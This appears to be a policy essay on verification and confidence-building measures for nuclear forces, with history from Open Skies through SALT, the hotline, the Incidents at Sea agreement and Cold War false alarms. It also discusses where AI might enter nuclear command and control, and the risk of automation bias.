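# Verification and Confidence-Building for AI-Enabled Nuclear Forces, and the Case for Building Them Before a Crisis

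## Verification, confidence-building and the place of AI in nuclear forces

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Since the 1960s some of them, above all the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), have used verification and confidence-building measures to check each other's nuclear promises and avoid an unintended war. Verification means collecting and judging evidence, for example through on-site inspections, on whether a state is keeping a specific commitment, such as a ceiling on missiles. A confidence-building measure is a step, often voluntary, that lowers the risk of one state misreading another's actions or intentions, and it need not limit anyone's weapons. Hotlines between leaders and advance notice of missile tests mainly serve this second purpose.

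Diplomats designed verification and confidence-building measures around missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can count, and around crises in which people collect the facts and give the advice. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering the warning systems, surveillance and staff work that leaders would rely on when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, and it is not obvious how far the existing measures apply to it.

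### Checking promises and preventing misreadings

Verification begins with a treaty text that defines what the parties may do. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) lists four further stages. Monitoring collects data, and analysis turns it into a picture of the other side's forces. In evaluation, political leaders decide whether that picture amounts to compliance. In resolution, they decide how to respond to a suspected breach. They can raise it with the other government, change their own forces or, at the extreme, leave the treaty. Evaluation requires judgement because the data almost always leave some doubt. The US standard has therefore been the ability to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to offset it, rather than certainty.

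Most of the data come from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors that check a treaty from outside the other state's territory. The United States and Russia would run these anyway, for ordinary intelligence. On-site inspections, in which one party's inspectors visit the other's facilities under agreed rules, happen only because a treaty provides for them. Access sufficient to prove compliance may also reveal enough to weaken the inspected state, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. It is most severe for warheads, because the inspector wants to confirm that an object is real and the owner cannot let anyone learn how it works. An information barrier partly solves this problem by measuring the secret object and showing the inspector only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

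Confidence-building measures are looser arrangements. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* starts from the standard definition: "planned procedures to prevent hostilities, to avert escalation, to reduce military tension" and to build trust between countries. These procedures can be modest. An incident channel is an agreed line for warning another state about a serious accident or malfunction. In a fail-safe review, a state examines on its own how someone could use its nuclear systems by mistake, without authority or through manipulation, and can then tell other states that it has done so. Congress ordered a review of this kind in the defence law for fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

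The same information can serve either verification or confidence-building. Missiles under test radio back data on their flight, called telemetry. Under START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty, each side needed the other's telemetry to check for tests of forbidden new missile types. The successor treaty, New START, counted actual warheads and did not limit new missile types, so telemetry was no longer necessary for verification, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. The two countries agreed to keep exchanging a little of it to build confidence.

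Roughly speaking, verification deals with bad faith and confidence-building with mistakes, so either can work alone but leaves a gap. A state can be well under its missile ceiling and satisfy every inspector, yet still launch a research rocket that another state's radar crew mistakes for the start of an attack. Verification cannot help in those minutes, but a notice sent the week before can. A hotline works even between governments that have agreed to no limits. But it cannot settle whether anybody is cheating, because a leader who was planning an attack would send the same reassuring message as one who was not.

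Governments disagree about whether confidence-building is enough by itself. Puscas reports that in the international talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan and the Non-Aligned Movement held that confidence-building measures cannot replace binding rules, while Türkiye wanted to give them priority. The United Kingdom argued that even a binding treaty would need them in order to work.

### From the sensor to the launch order

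Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, support the decision and carry orders. The American system has some 250 components. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe it as a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design. It has to satisfy an "always/never" rule, which requires that a president's launch order always get through and that a weapon never go off without one. Changes that help meet one requirement can easily make it harder to meet the other.

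If Russia launched a land-based missile at the United States, an infrared satellite would detect the hot plume about a minute later, according to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons. The rocket would still be burning, since the burn lasts four to seven minutes. The data would go at once to several command centres, including those of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, and Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. Ground radars would then pick up the missile in mid-flight. The warning system draws on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", a phrase quoted by the Congressional Research Service, because a fault in an infrared camera is unlikely to produce the same false picture on a radar.

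If the warning holds up, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who assess the situation and explain the options. The president alone decides, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the decision, as the Congressional Research Service points out in a note on launch authority. The president then proves his or her identity with personal codes, and Strategic Command carries out the order.

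All this has to happen within the missile's flight time. A missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, estimates that the president would have "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. The estimates may be closer than they look, since ten minutes is an upper limit and includes the briefing.

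A submarine attack leaves even less time. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published, stated that US Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If an incoming missile's flight lasts fifteen minutes, subtracting those seven minutes and one for detection leaves seven for the radar check, the conference and the decision together.

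These are American figures. Other states' arrangements are more opaque and differ a good deal. In China, for instance, the term NC3 refers mainly to the software of command systems, according to Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

### Launch on warning and second-strike forces

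A president could wait until incoming missiles land before deciding whether to retaliate. The pressure to decide sooner comes from launch on warning, the option to fire missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Missiles in silos cannot move, and an attacker knows where they are, so a government that waits may lose them. In a 1968 history held in the National Security Archive collection, the US Strategic Air Command called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at US silos. The option entered US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

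The alternative is to absorb the attack and strike back with whatever is left. This gives a president more time and makes a response to a false alarm less likely, as the Council on Foreign Relations observes, though any nuclear detonation on US territory would be a catastrophe. Waiting is tolerable only for a state with a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, such as those on submarines and mobile missiles.

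Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike matter to both sides. If a first strike could destroy everything a state has, that state must fire early or not at all, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to go first. Submarines hidden at sea remove most of the reward for going first and most of the penalty for waiting. Su and colleagues define strategic stability in these terms, as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. AI can therefore shorten a country's decision time even if the country's own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) uses no AI. This can happen if an adversary's AI makes the country's submarines easier to find, or if the country believes that it might.

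The United States has a survivable force but also keeps the option of prompt launch. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study requested by Congress, agreed that survivable weapons make a decision less urgent and recommended investing in them. But it advised against giving up prompt launch, because the capability complicates an attacker's planning and because waiting could sometimes leave the country worse off. Critics answer that US sensors gave false warning several times during the Cold War, and that a president who could not launch in haste would have to wait for better information. According to the Congressional Research Service summary, defenders reply that a president can always wait and would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That reply is less convincing in a crisis, when an attack would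 seem plausible.

### Rules, learned models and where they can enter

Computers have been part of this chain almost from the beginning. In the late 1950s, an American system called SAGE used one of the first computer networks to connect the centres that controlled anti-aircraft missiles and fighters. Automation of that generation is rule-based, meaning that programmers write out the instructions and someone can later trace how an input led to an output. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, notes that rule-based systems are already part of NC3 and work well when inputs are predictable, but less well in complex and uncertain situations.

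Unlike older automation, machine learning does not rely on rules written by programmers. During training, the computer adjusts a vast set of internal numbers, called parameters, until they capture patterns in example data, then applies them to new inputs. Deep learning does this with many layers of simple computing units, loosely modelled on neurons. Large language models are deep-learning systems that learn from enormous bodies of text to predict the next fragment of a sequence, which enables them to write summaries, answer questions and recommend courses of action. The difference from older automation matters for verification because, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a person who examines the parameters of an advanced model generally cannot recover the rules by which it works.

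The same article points out that outsiders do not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command. The possible openings are easier to list:

- Early warning, where software could combine satellite and radar data and judge whether an attack is under way.
- Intelligence, meaning the sifting of images and signals to find and track another state's forces.
- Planning before a conflict, such as working out the best flight path for a cruise missile, and choosing new targets during one.
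- Decision support: software that sorts, summarises or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person.
- Communications. The Pentagon is already moving parts of NC3 onto what Cortino and Murphy call internet-like networks, and AI could help to move information and analysis along them faster.
- Maintenance, where a model predicts which part of a missile or aircraft is about to fail.
- Delivery vehicles, the missiles, aircraft and underwater craft that carry the weapon, where AI could improve guidance after the launch decision.

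The stakes vary widely across this list. An error in a maintenance forecast usually wastes a spare part, but a president could receive a mistaken warning assessment with only a few minutes to respond.

Hardly anyone proposes letting a machine make the launch decision, and several governments have promised human control, meaning that people with enough time and information to judge will decide on nuclear use. The time and information matter most. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a chain in which AI handles everything from the raw sensor data to a high-confidence recommendation, and a leader then says yes or no. That leader is in the loop but has nothing to go on except the machine's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, makes this worse.

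### How random inspection deters cheating

Inspectors almost never have the time or the permission to check everything. They can still make cheating risky by checking a few items at random. Suppose a treaty covers 100 items, 10 of them break the rules, and inspectors pick 18. (New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, though of bases, and not by lottery.) The chance that the first pick is clean is 90/100. If it is, the chance for the next is 89/99, and so on down to 73/83 for the eighteenth. Multiplied together these give 0.124, so the inspectors find at least one violation with a probability of about 88 per cent. In general, for N items, D violations and m inspections without repeats,

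P = 1 − C(N − D, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a.

The chance of detection depends on the number of violations and the fraction of items that inspectors check. With the same 18 checks among 100 items, inspectors have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one violation if there are five, 33 per cent if there are two and 18 per cent if there is only one. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding a single violation, they would have to check 90 items. Random checks are therefore good at stopping large-scale cheating but poor at finding one hidden weapon.

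Deterrence does not need near-certainty, however. A state that would gain G by cheating unnoticed and lose L if caught has no reason to cheat when P × L is greater than (1 − P) × G, where P is the chance of being caught. If P is 88 per cent, the gain would have to be about seven times the loss to make cheating worthwhile. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, considers a much harder case, a search for nuclear warheads hidden among 7,852 Starlink satellites. If a state has hidden five warheads, inspecting a random tenth of the satellites, with a 90 per cent chance of recognising a warhead on each visit, has a 37 per cent chance of exposing it. Huber thinks this may be enough to deter, and by the formula above it is if the loss is at least 1.7 times the gain. Other governments determine the size of that loss, and if they do nothing about violations,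 no inspection rate will deter anyone.

The formula also assumes a fixed, countable population, and a cheater will attack that assumption first. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, warned that the inspected side may tamper with the population to lower the odds of detection. The inspected side must not control the selection either. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, calculate that if the owner of 1,000 data items, ten of them bad, can secretly draw a 10 per cent sample five times and show only the best result, the chance of escaping detection rises from 35 to 88 per cent.

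Even an honest random draw covers only declared items. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency's earlier safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. But the National Academies note that if a state has agreed to list every weapon, a single unlisted one is a violation in itself, and nobody has to argue about what it means.

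Inspection also assumes that the inspector can recognise a violation on sight. An extra missile in a silo can be recognised this way, but a program running in a warning centre may not be, and it is not clear what the inspector would even count.

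## Satellites, the hotline and rules at sea, 1955 to 1979

In the 1950s the Soviet Union was not willing to let inspectors in. On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the Soviet Union, Britain and France, President Eisenhower proposed what became known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints, and each would let the other photograph its territory from the air without limit. Eisenhower meant this partly as a test of whether the Soviets were serious about disarmament, according to the article *Open Skies*, and partly as a way to see past the secrecy around their forces.

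Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the idea at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), the American diplomat who kept the record, described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said the flights would only help each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower replied that he wanted a first concrete step to relieve the fear of surprise attack. He told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that during the war Zhukov would have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

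Eisenhower's example rather helped Khrushchev's case, because a photograph showing that no bombers are preparing to take off also shows an attacker where the airfield is. The Soviet Union also had more secrecy to lose, since its officials could already learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings. In 1955 it had far fewer bombers able to reach the other side, and secrecy helped to hide that.

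Experts from ten NATO and Warsaw Pact countries tried again in November 1958, at a Geneva conference on preventing surprise attack. American officials had prepared for "discussions (not negotiations)" (Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack, 1958). The Soviet Union held, in a Moscow broadcast that the CIA (1958) transcribed, that measures against surprise attack were useless without some disarmament. The delegations never agreed on an agenda and went home on 18 December without a date for another meeting. The chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, told reporters that the West wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information. He said the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*.

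The Soviet refusal was not absolute. Two months before the Geneva conference, CIA's *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958) cited recent expert talks on nuclear testing as evidence that the Soviets might accept some inspection if they expected to gain from the agreement. At the conference, the West offered inspection without disarmament, and inspection was the part of an agreement the Soviets wanted least.

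Meanwhile the United States took its photographs without permission. American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. That August an American satellite returned its first film, and the Soviet Union soon had photographic satellites of its own.

### The hotline

In October 1962, when the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through embassies, cable offices and the radio. Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October, which hinted at a settlement, took about half a day to reach Washington in full. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered it, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with the stiffer demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. When Khrushchev finally agreed to withdraw, on 28 October, Moscow broadcast that letter too, because radio was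 quicker than the diplomatic route. Slow messages are dangerous partly because a leader may answer a position that the other has already abandoned, while ships and aircraft keep moving.

*Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (Watt, 2023) traces the hotline to these difficulties. The two governments signed the memorandum creating it on 20 June 1963, eight months after the crisis. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader agreements would follow.

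The hotline, despite its nickname, the "red phone", was a telegraph line between machines that printed text. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes its two routes, a transatlantic cable and a radio circuit. Each side wrote in its own language and left the translation to the other. With text, translators had the exact words, leaders had time to consult, and both governments had the same record. Over a telephone, interpreters would have had to work at the speed of speech, and a leader might have misheard or answered in anger.

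Each government promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hotline* reproduces the American view that the line should be for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation. In September 1971 the two countries agreed to add two satellite circuits and more terminals.

The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin that they were going only to investigate, which Soviet ships in the area could not have told from watching the aircraft. Two days later Kosygin used it to warn of Soviet action, including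 military action, unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A ceasefire took hold that day.

During the October 1973 war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to complain to President Nixon that Israel was breaking a ceasefire with Egypt. But the most alarming Soviet message of the war, a warning on 24 October that Soviet troops might intervene alone, went through the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who read it to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger over an ordinary telephone. That night the United States put its forces, including nuclear forces, on a higher alert. Nobody can show that the hotline prevented a wider war in either year. The *Liberty* message is the clearest example of the hotline working as its designers intended, because it explained a movement that the other side could easily have misread.

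### What satellites could count

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, ended in Moscow on 26 May 1972 with two agreements that limited the weapons themselves. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. A State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory. The method chosen was national technical means, mainly satellites.

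*SALT I*, from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the text of the rules that made this workable. Each party agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means, which would rule out, for instance, blinding a satellite's camera. Each also agreed not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede verification, such as a cover over a new silo. The second promise did not require either side to change its current practices for building or overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so.

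In 1955 Khrushchev treated overhead photography as espionage, but in a 1972 agreement his successors promised not to obstruct it. By then the United States and the Soviet Union each had satellites passing over the other's territory, with or without permission. The Soviet Union could therefore accept verification without admitting foreign inspectors. In effect, the agreement gave legal protection to spying that was already happening, so it reduced secrecy very little.

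Satellite photographs still needed interpreting, so the parties set up a Standing Consultative Commission where officials could raise suspicions in private. One case it dealt with began in 1973, when American satellites detected new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design. The Interim Agreement banned new silos for intercontinental missiles, so these looked like a violation. The Soviets answered that they were hardened control centres for launching existing missiles. The US government accepted this explanation after several years of questions, further pictures and other intelligence gathered as construction continued. Critics were less satisfied, and the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* still listed the silos first among alleged violations.

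The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that negotiators chose to limit launchers partly because each side could monitor them. A silo is a large concrete shaft that takes a long time to build and never moves, while spare missiles can be stored in a warehouse and warheads are smaller still. An empty silo is harmless, but the negotiators hoped that limiting launchers would serve as a proxy for limiting the weapons themselves.

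That hope was already failing in 1972. Both countries were developing the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The American Minuteman III carried three. A silo holding one counted as a single launcher, the same as a silo holding a single-warhead missile, and a satellite could not tell them apart when the lids were closed. A country could therefore triple the warheads on those missiles and stay within the freeze. Potter (1977) recounts that from 1965 opponents of MIRVs added the difficulty of verifying a ban to their older complaint that the weapon undermined deterrence, and that its supporters rarely challenged either premise. The supporters still won the argument about deployment.

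SALT II, which took most of the 1970s to negotiate, dealt with the problem through counting rules. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that the outline settled in the mid-1970s allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be MIRV systems. To apply the lower ceiling, the parties had to know which launchers held MIRVs, and they agreed to count them by type rather than by individual silo. Under the agreed statement that Law Insider reproduces, every launcher of a type developed and tested for missiles with MIRVs counted as a MIRV launcher, except those used for tests and training.

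The rule relied on flight tests, which are much harder to hide than the contents of a silo. A military will not readily trust a multiple-warhead missile that it has never flown, and the other side's radars and ships can watch the warheads separate and come down. If a country had 300 silos of one type and put MIRVs in only 100 of them, all 300 would still count against the MIRV ceiling. The country would use up 200 places under the ceiling on missiles without MIRVs, but it would gain nothing by lying about which silos held them. The American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* also barred each side from testing an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had already carried in tests. For some weapons, the parties also agreed to build in visible differences so that analysts could tell the versions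 apart in photographs.

Under these rules, both sides accepted an assumed maximum number of warheads for each missile, because nobody could observe how many were actually on board. Cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly to their targets, were even harder to verify. Their appearance, their test flights and the ships or aircraft carrying them did not reliably show their range or whether their warheads were nuclear, and they became one of the most contentious issues in the talks. President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The following January, days after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering it.

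### Accidents and close encounters

The SALT delegations also produced two agreements about mistakes, both signed on 30 September 1971. One was the hotline upgrade, which a special working group of the delegations negotiated, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). The other was the Accidents Measures Agreement. In it the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to maintain and improve their own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They also promised to tell each other at once about several kinds of event:

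- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war;
- unidentified objects on a missile warning system, or signs of interference with that system or its communications, if these could create such a risk;
- planned missile launches that would go beyond national territory in the direction of the other country, which required notice in advance.

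In the first case, the country that owned the weapon also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Urgent messages would go over the hotline. This early incident channel covered faults in warning systems as well as weapons, but had no inspections to back it up. Each government judged for itself whether an event was serious enough to report, and would have had to admit the failure just when it was most worried about looking vulnerable.

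Accidents between the two navies were far more common. American and Soviet crews followed each other closely to gather intelligence, and often tried to frighten each other off by flying low over ships, pointing guns and practising attack runs. The American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan on 10 May 1967 (Australian Naval Institute, *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*). A year later a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes by the carrier *Essex*, killing its whole crew.

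The United States proposed talks in April 1968. The Soviet Union accepted only in November 1970, at about the time that one of its destroyers came off worse in a collision with the British carrier *Ark Royal*. Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII* (2018) attributes the Soviet decision to that collision. The navies met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the next May. They disagreed mainly over whether to set minimum distances for ships and aircraft, as the Soviets wanted, or general standards of conduct, as the US Navy preferred. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that the Soviets gave way on the understanding that they could raise the matter again. The Americans also kept rules for encounters between submarines out of the text, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*.

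John Warner, the US navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972, the day before the SALT documents were signed. Pedrozo (2012) sets out the rules in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. Ships had to keep clear of each other and stay out of the way of carriers launching or recovering aircraft. They could follow another ship to watch it, but not embarrass or endanger it. The agreement banned mock attacks, shining lights onto a ship's bridge and performing aerobatics over ships. Crews in sight of each other had to signal what they were doing, using the international code or other agreed signals, and each country had to give public notice before dangerous activities on the high seas. A protocol in 1973 extended the ban on mock attacks to civilian ships.

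The two navies sent complaints through naval attachés, and their officers met once a year to review them. Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American team at the first review in 1973, told his delegation to take no interest in secrets. "We are not on any intelligence missions", he said (Winkler, 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*). When the Soviet admiral demanded to know where his lost luggage was, Weinel answered, as a joke, that the Americans had not finished searching it, which was untrue. The admiral took this for candour and praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of the visit. The joke worked because the agreement needed so little trust. Both navies had already seen the behaviour in question, and they could discuss it without opening a base or disclosing a capability.

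### How much did the naval agreement change?

Supporters usually quote Pedrozo's figure, taken from an article by a retired American admiral, that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. The Federation of American Scientists notes that John Lehman, who then held Warner's former post at the head of the navy, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Pedrozo adds that nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Middle East war without a serious incident.

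These numbers are not very reliable. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a history of the subject, reports that the book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, and more than 300 reportable incidents since then. At the retired admiral's rate of 100 incidents a year, three years would exceed the first total, so his figure and the book's cannot measure the same thing. The book's totals average about nine a year before the agreement and about seven a year afterwards, up to 2016, a modest drop. But the later total includes encounters with China, so the comparison is unfair to the agreement with the Soviet Union.

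The timing also makes it harder to credit the agreement with the drop in incidents. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, note that incidents at sea had already fallen markedly from late 1968 through 1969, with no agreement in force, and rose again in 1970. Some fall from that peak might have happened anyway. Redden and Saunders also list reasons why both countries wanted fewer collisions by then. Relations were improving, and the Soviet navy had begun sending its own spy ships and aircraft far from home, where American crews could harass them in return. Soviet admirals worried about young, inexperienced captains. Above all, both governments feared that a clash between large fleets could escalate out of control. Any of these reasons could have led to both the agreement and the drop in incidents.

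Better relations cannot be the whole explanation, because the agreement outlasted them. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, but a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the right place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped", and that after Soviet complaints the Americans had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers. Later that year, Soviet ships harassed crews searching for the wreck of a South Korean airliner that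 a Soviet fighter had shot down. The US Navy protested through the agreement, and its commander said the harassment ended.

This is better evidence than the annual totals because it ties a complaint to a change in behaviour, but it comes mostly from American officers with a stake in the agreement. The dissertation *Cold War at sea* similarly concludes that direct contact between the navies did more to change their conduct than conventional diplomacy had. The agreement did not end the rivalry. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ones that were challenging Soviet claims over coastal waters in the Black Sea. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* summarises a talk in which Yuan Zhang, a Chinese historian, argued that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation. Lacy (1991), in *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building*, was unenthusiastic about naval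 measures in general and sorted them into the "manageable but marginal" and the unacceptable.

China's conduct suggests that rules at sea depend heavily on both sides wanting to avoid incidents. Redden and Saunders judge that the United States and China already had adequate rules for ships, and that China sometimes broke them on purpose to discourage American surveillance near its coast by making it riskier. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that "we care about national security more" than about the safety of personnel. A government that finds the danger useful has little reason to follow a rule against dangerous manoeuvres. Pedrozo adds that much of the harassment came from fishing boats and civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

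The Soviet-American agreement has remained the usual model, including for recent proposals about military AI. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, note that more pairs of states have copied it, but that incidents appear to be increasing again. They add a risk that the 1972 negotiators did not have to consider, that someone may break into a warship's computers. The 1972 rules cover behaviour that the other ship's crew can see, and a software intrusion may not be visible to them.

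## False alarms, inspections and advance notice, 1980 to 1991

On the morning of 9 November 1979, five months after Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, computer screens at NORAD and the Pentagon falsely showed a massive wave of incoming Soviet nuclear missiles. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, without him on board. Officers looked at the raw data from the infrared satellites and checked with the radar stations. Neither showed an attack, and the officers cancelled the alert within minutes, according to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

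The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating a Soviet attack, used to test NORAD's computers, had somehow moved onto the live display. Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Brezhnev wrote to Carter on 14 November that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement had anticipated alarming signs on a warning system, but the American reply still called the Soviet message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

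The next failure involved the test messages that NORAD's computers constantly sent to other command posts to check the lines. Each message had a space for the number of attacking missiles, normally filled with zeros. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later they showed 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and NORAD reported this within minutes. But false numbers kept appearing at various command posts, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference, then raised it to a more senior level. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The alert lasted just over half an hour, longer than a real submarine-launched missile would have taken to land.

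Engineers put the computers back into the same configuration, hoping to make the fault recur. On 6 June it did, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

In one famous story about these alarms, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and he was a minute from telephoning the president when a third withdrew the warning. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. The June date fits the hour of the call better, since the November alarm began shortly before nine in the morning.

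Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible step. People were able to catch every error because the satellites and radars still gave them correct data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. But Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argued that the officers might have acted differently if a Soviet missile test or a political crisis had coincided with the false numbers.

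The repairs went well beyond the chip. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, described an upgrade of the NORAD computers that was late, over budget and not performing well enough. In 1985 GAO told Congress that lax test procedures were to blame as well as the chip, and that correcting both had cost more than $16 million. A declassified timeline at the National Security Archive also records a new procedure under which Strategic Air Command would not raise its readiness until NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or data had arrived directly from the sensors.

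### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union's new warning satellites viewed American missile fields at a shallow angle to prevent false alarms. From that angle, a rising missile would stand out against the blackness of space and reflected sunlight would be faint. Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983, the sun, one satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up. The system gave a false alarm, probably because high clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite at that shallow angle, according to the reconstruction in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

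The computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported one missile launch, then more, five in all. It rated the warning as highly reliable, according to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had no confirmation from a telescope or radar, and the radars would not have detected real missiles until about halfway through their flight. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so he decided that nobody would start a war with five, and he reported a false alarm.

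Petrov was right, but he had reasoned from a belief about American strategy and had no independent reading to compare with the satellite's. Forden points out that if the sunlight had looked like hundreds of launches, the same reasoning would have supported the alarm. The Soviet Union later placed a satellite in a different orbit, apparently to view the American missile fields from a second angle.

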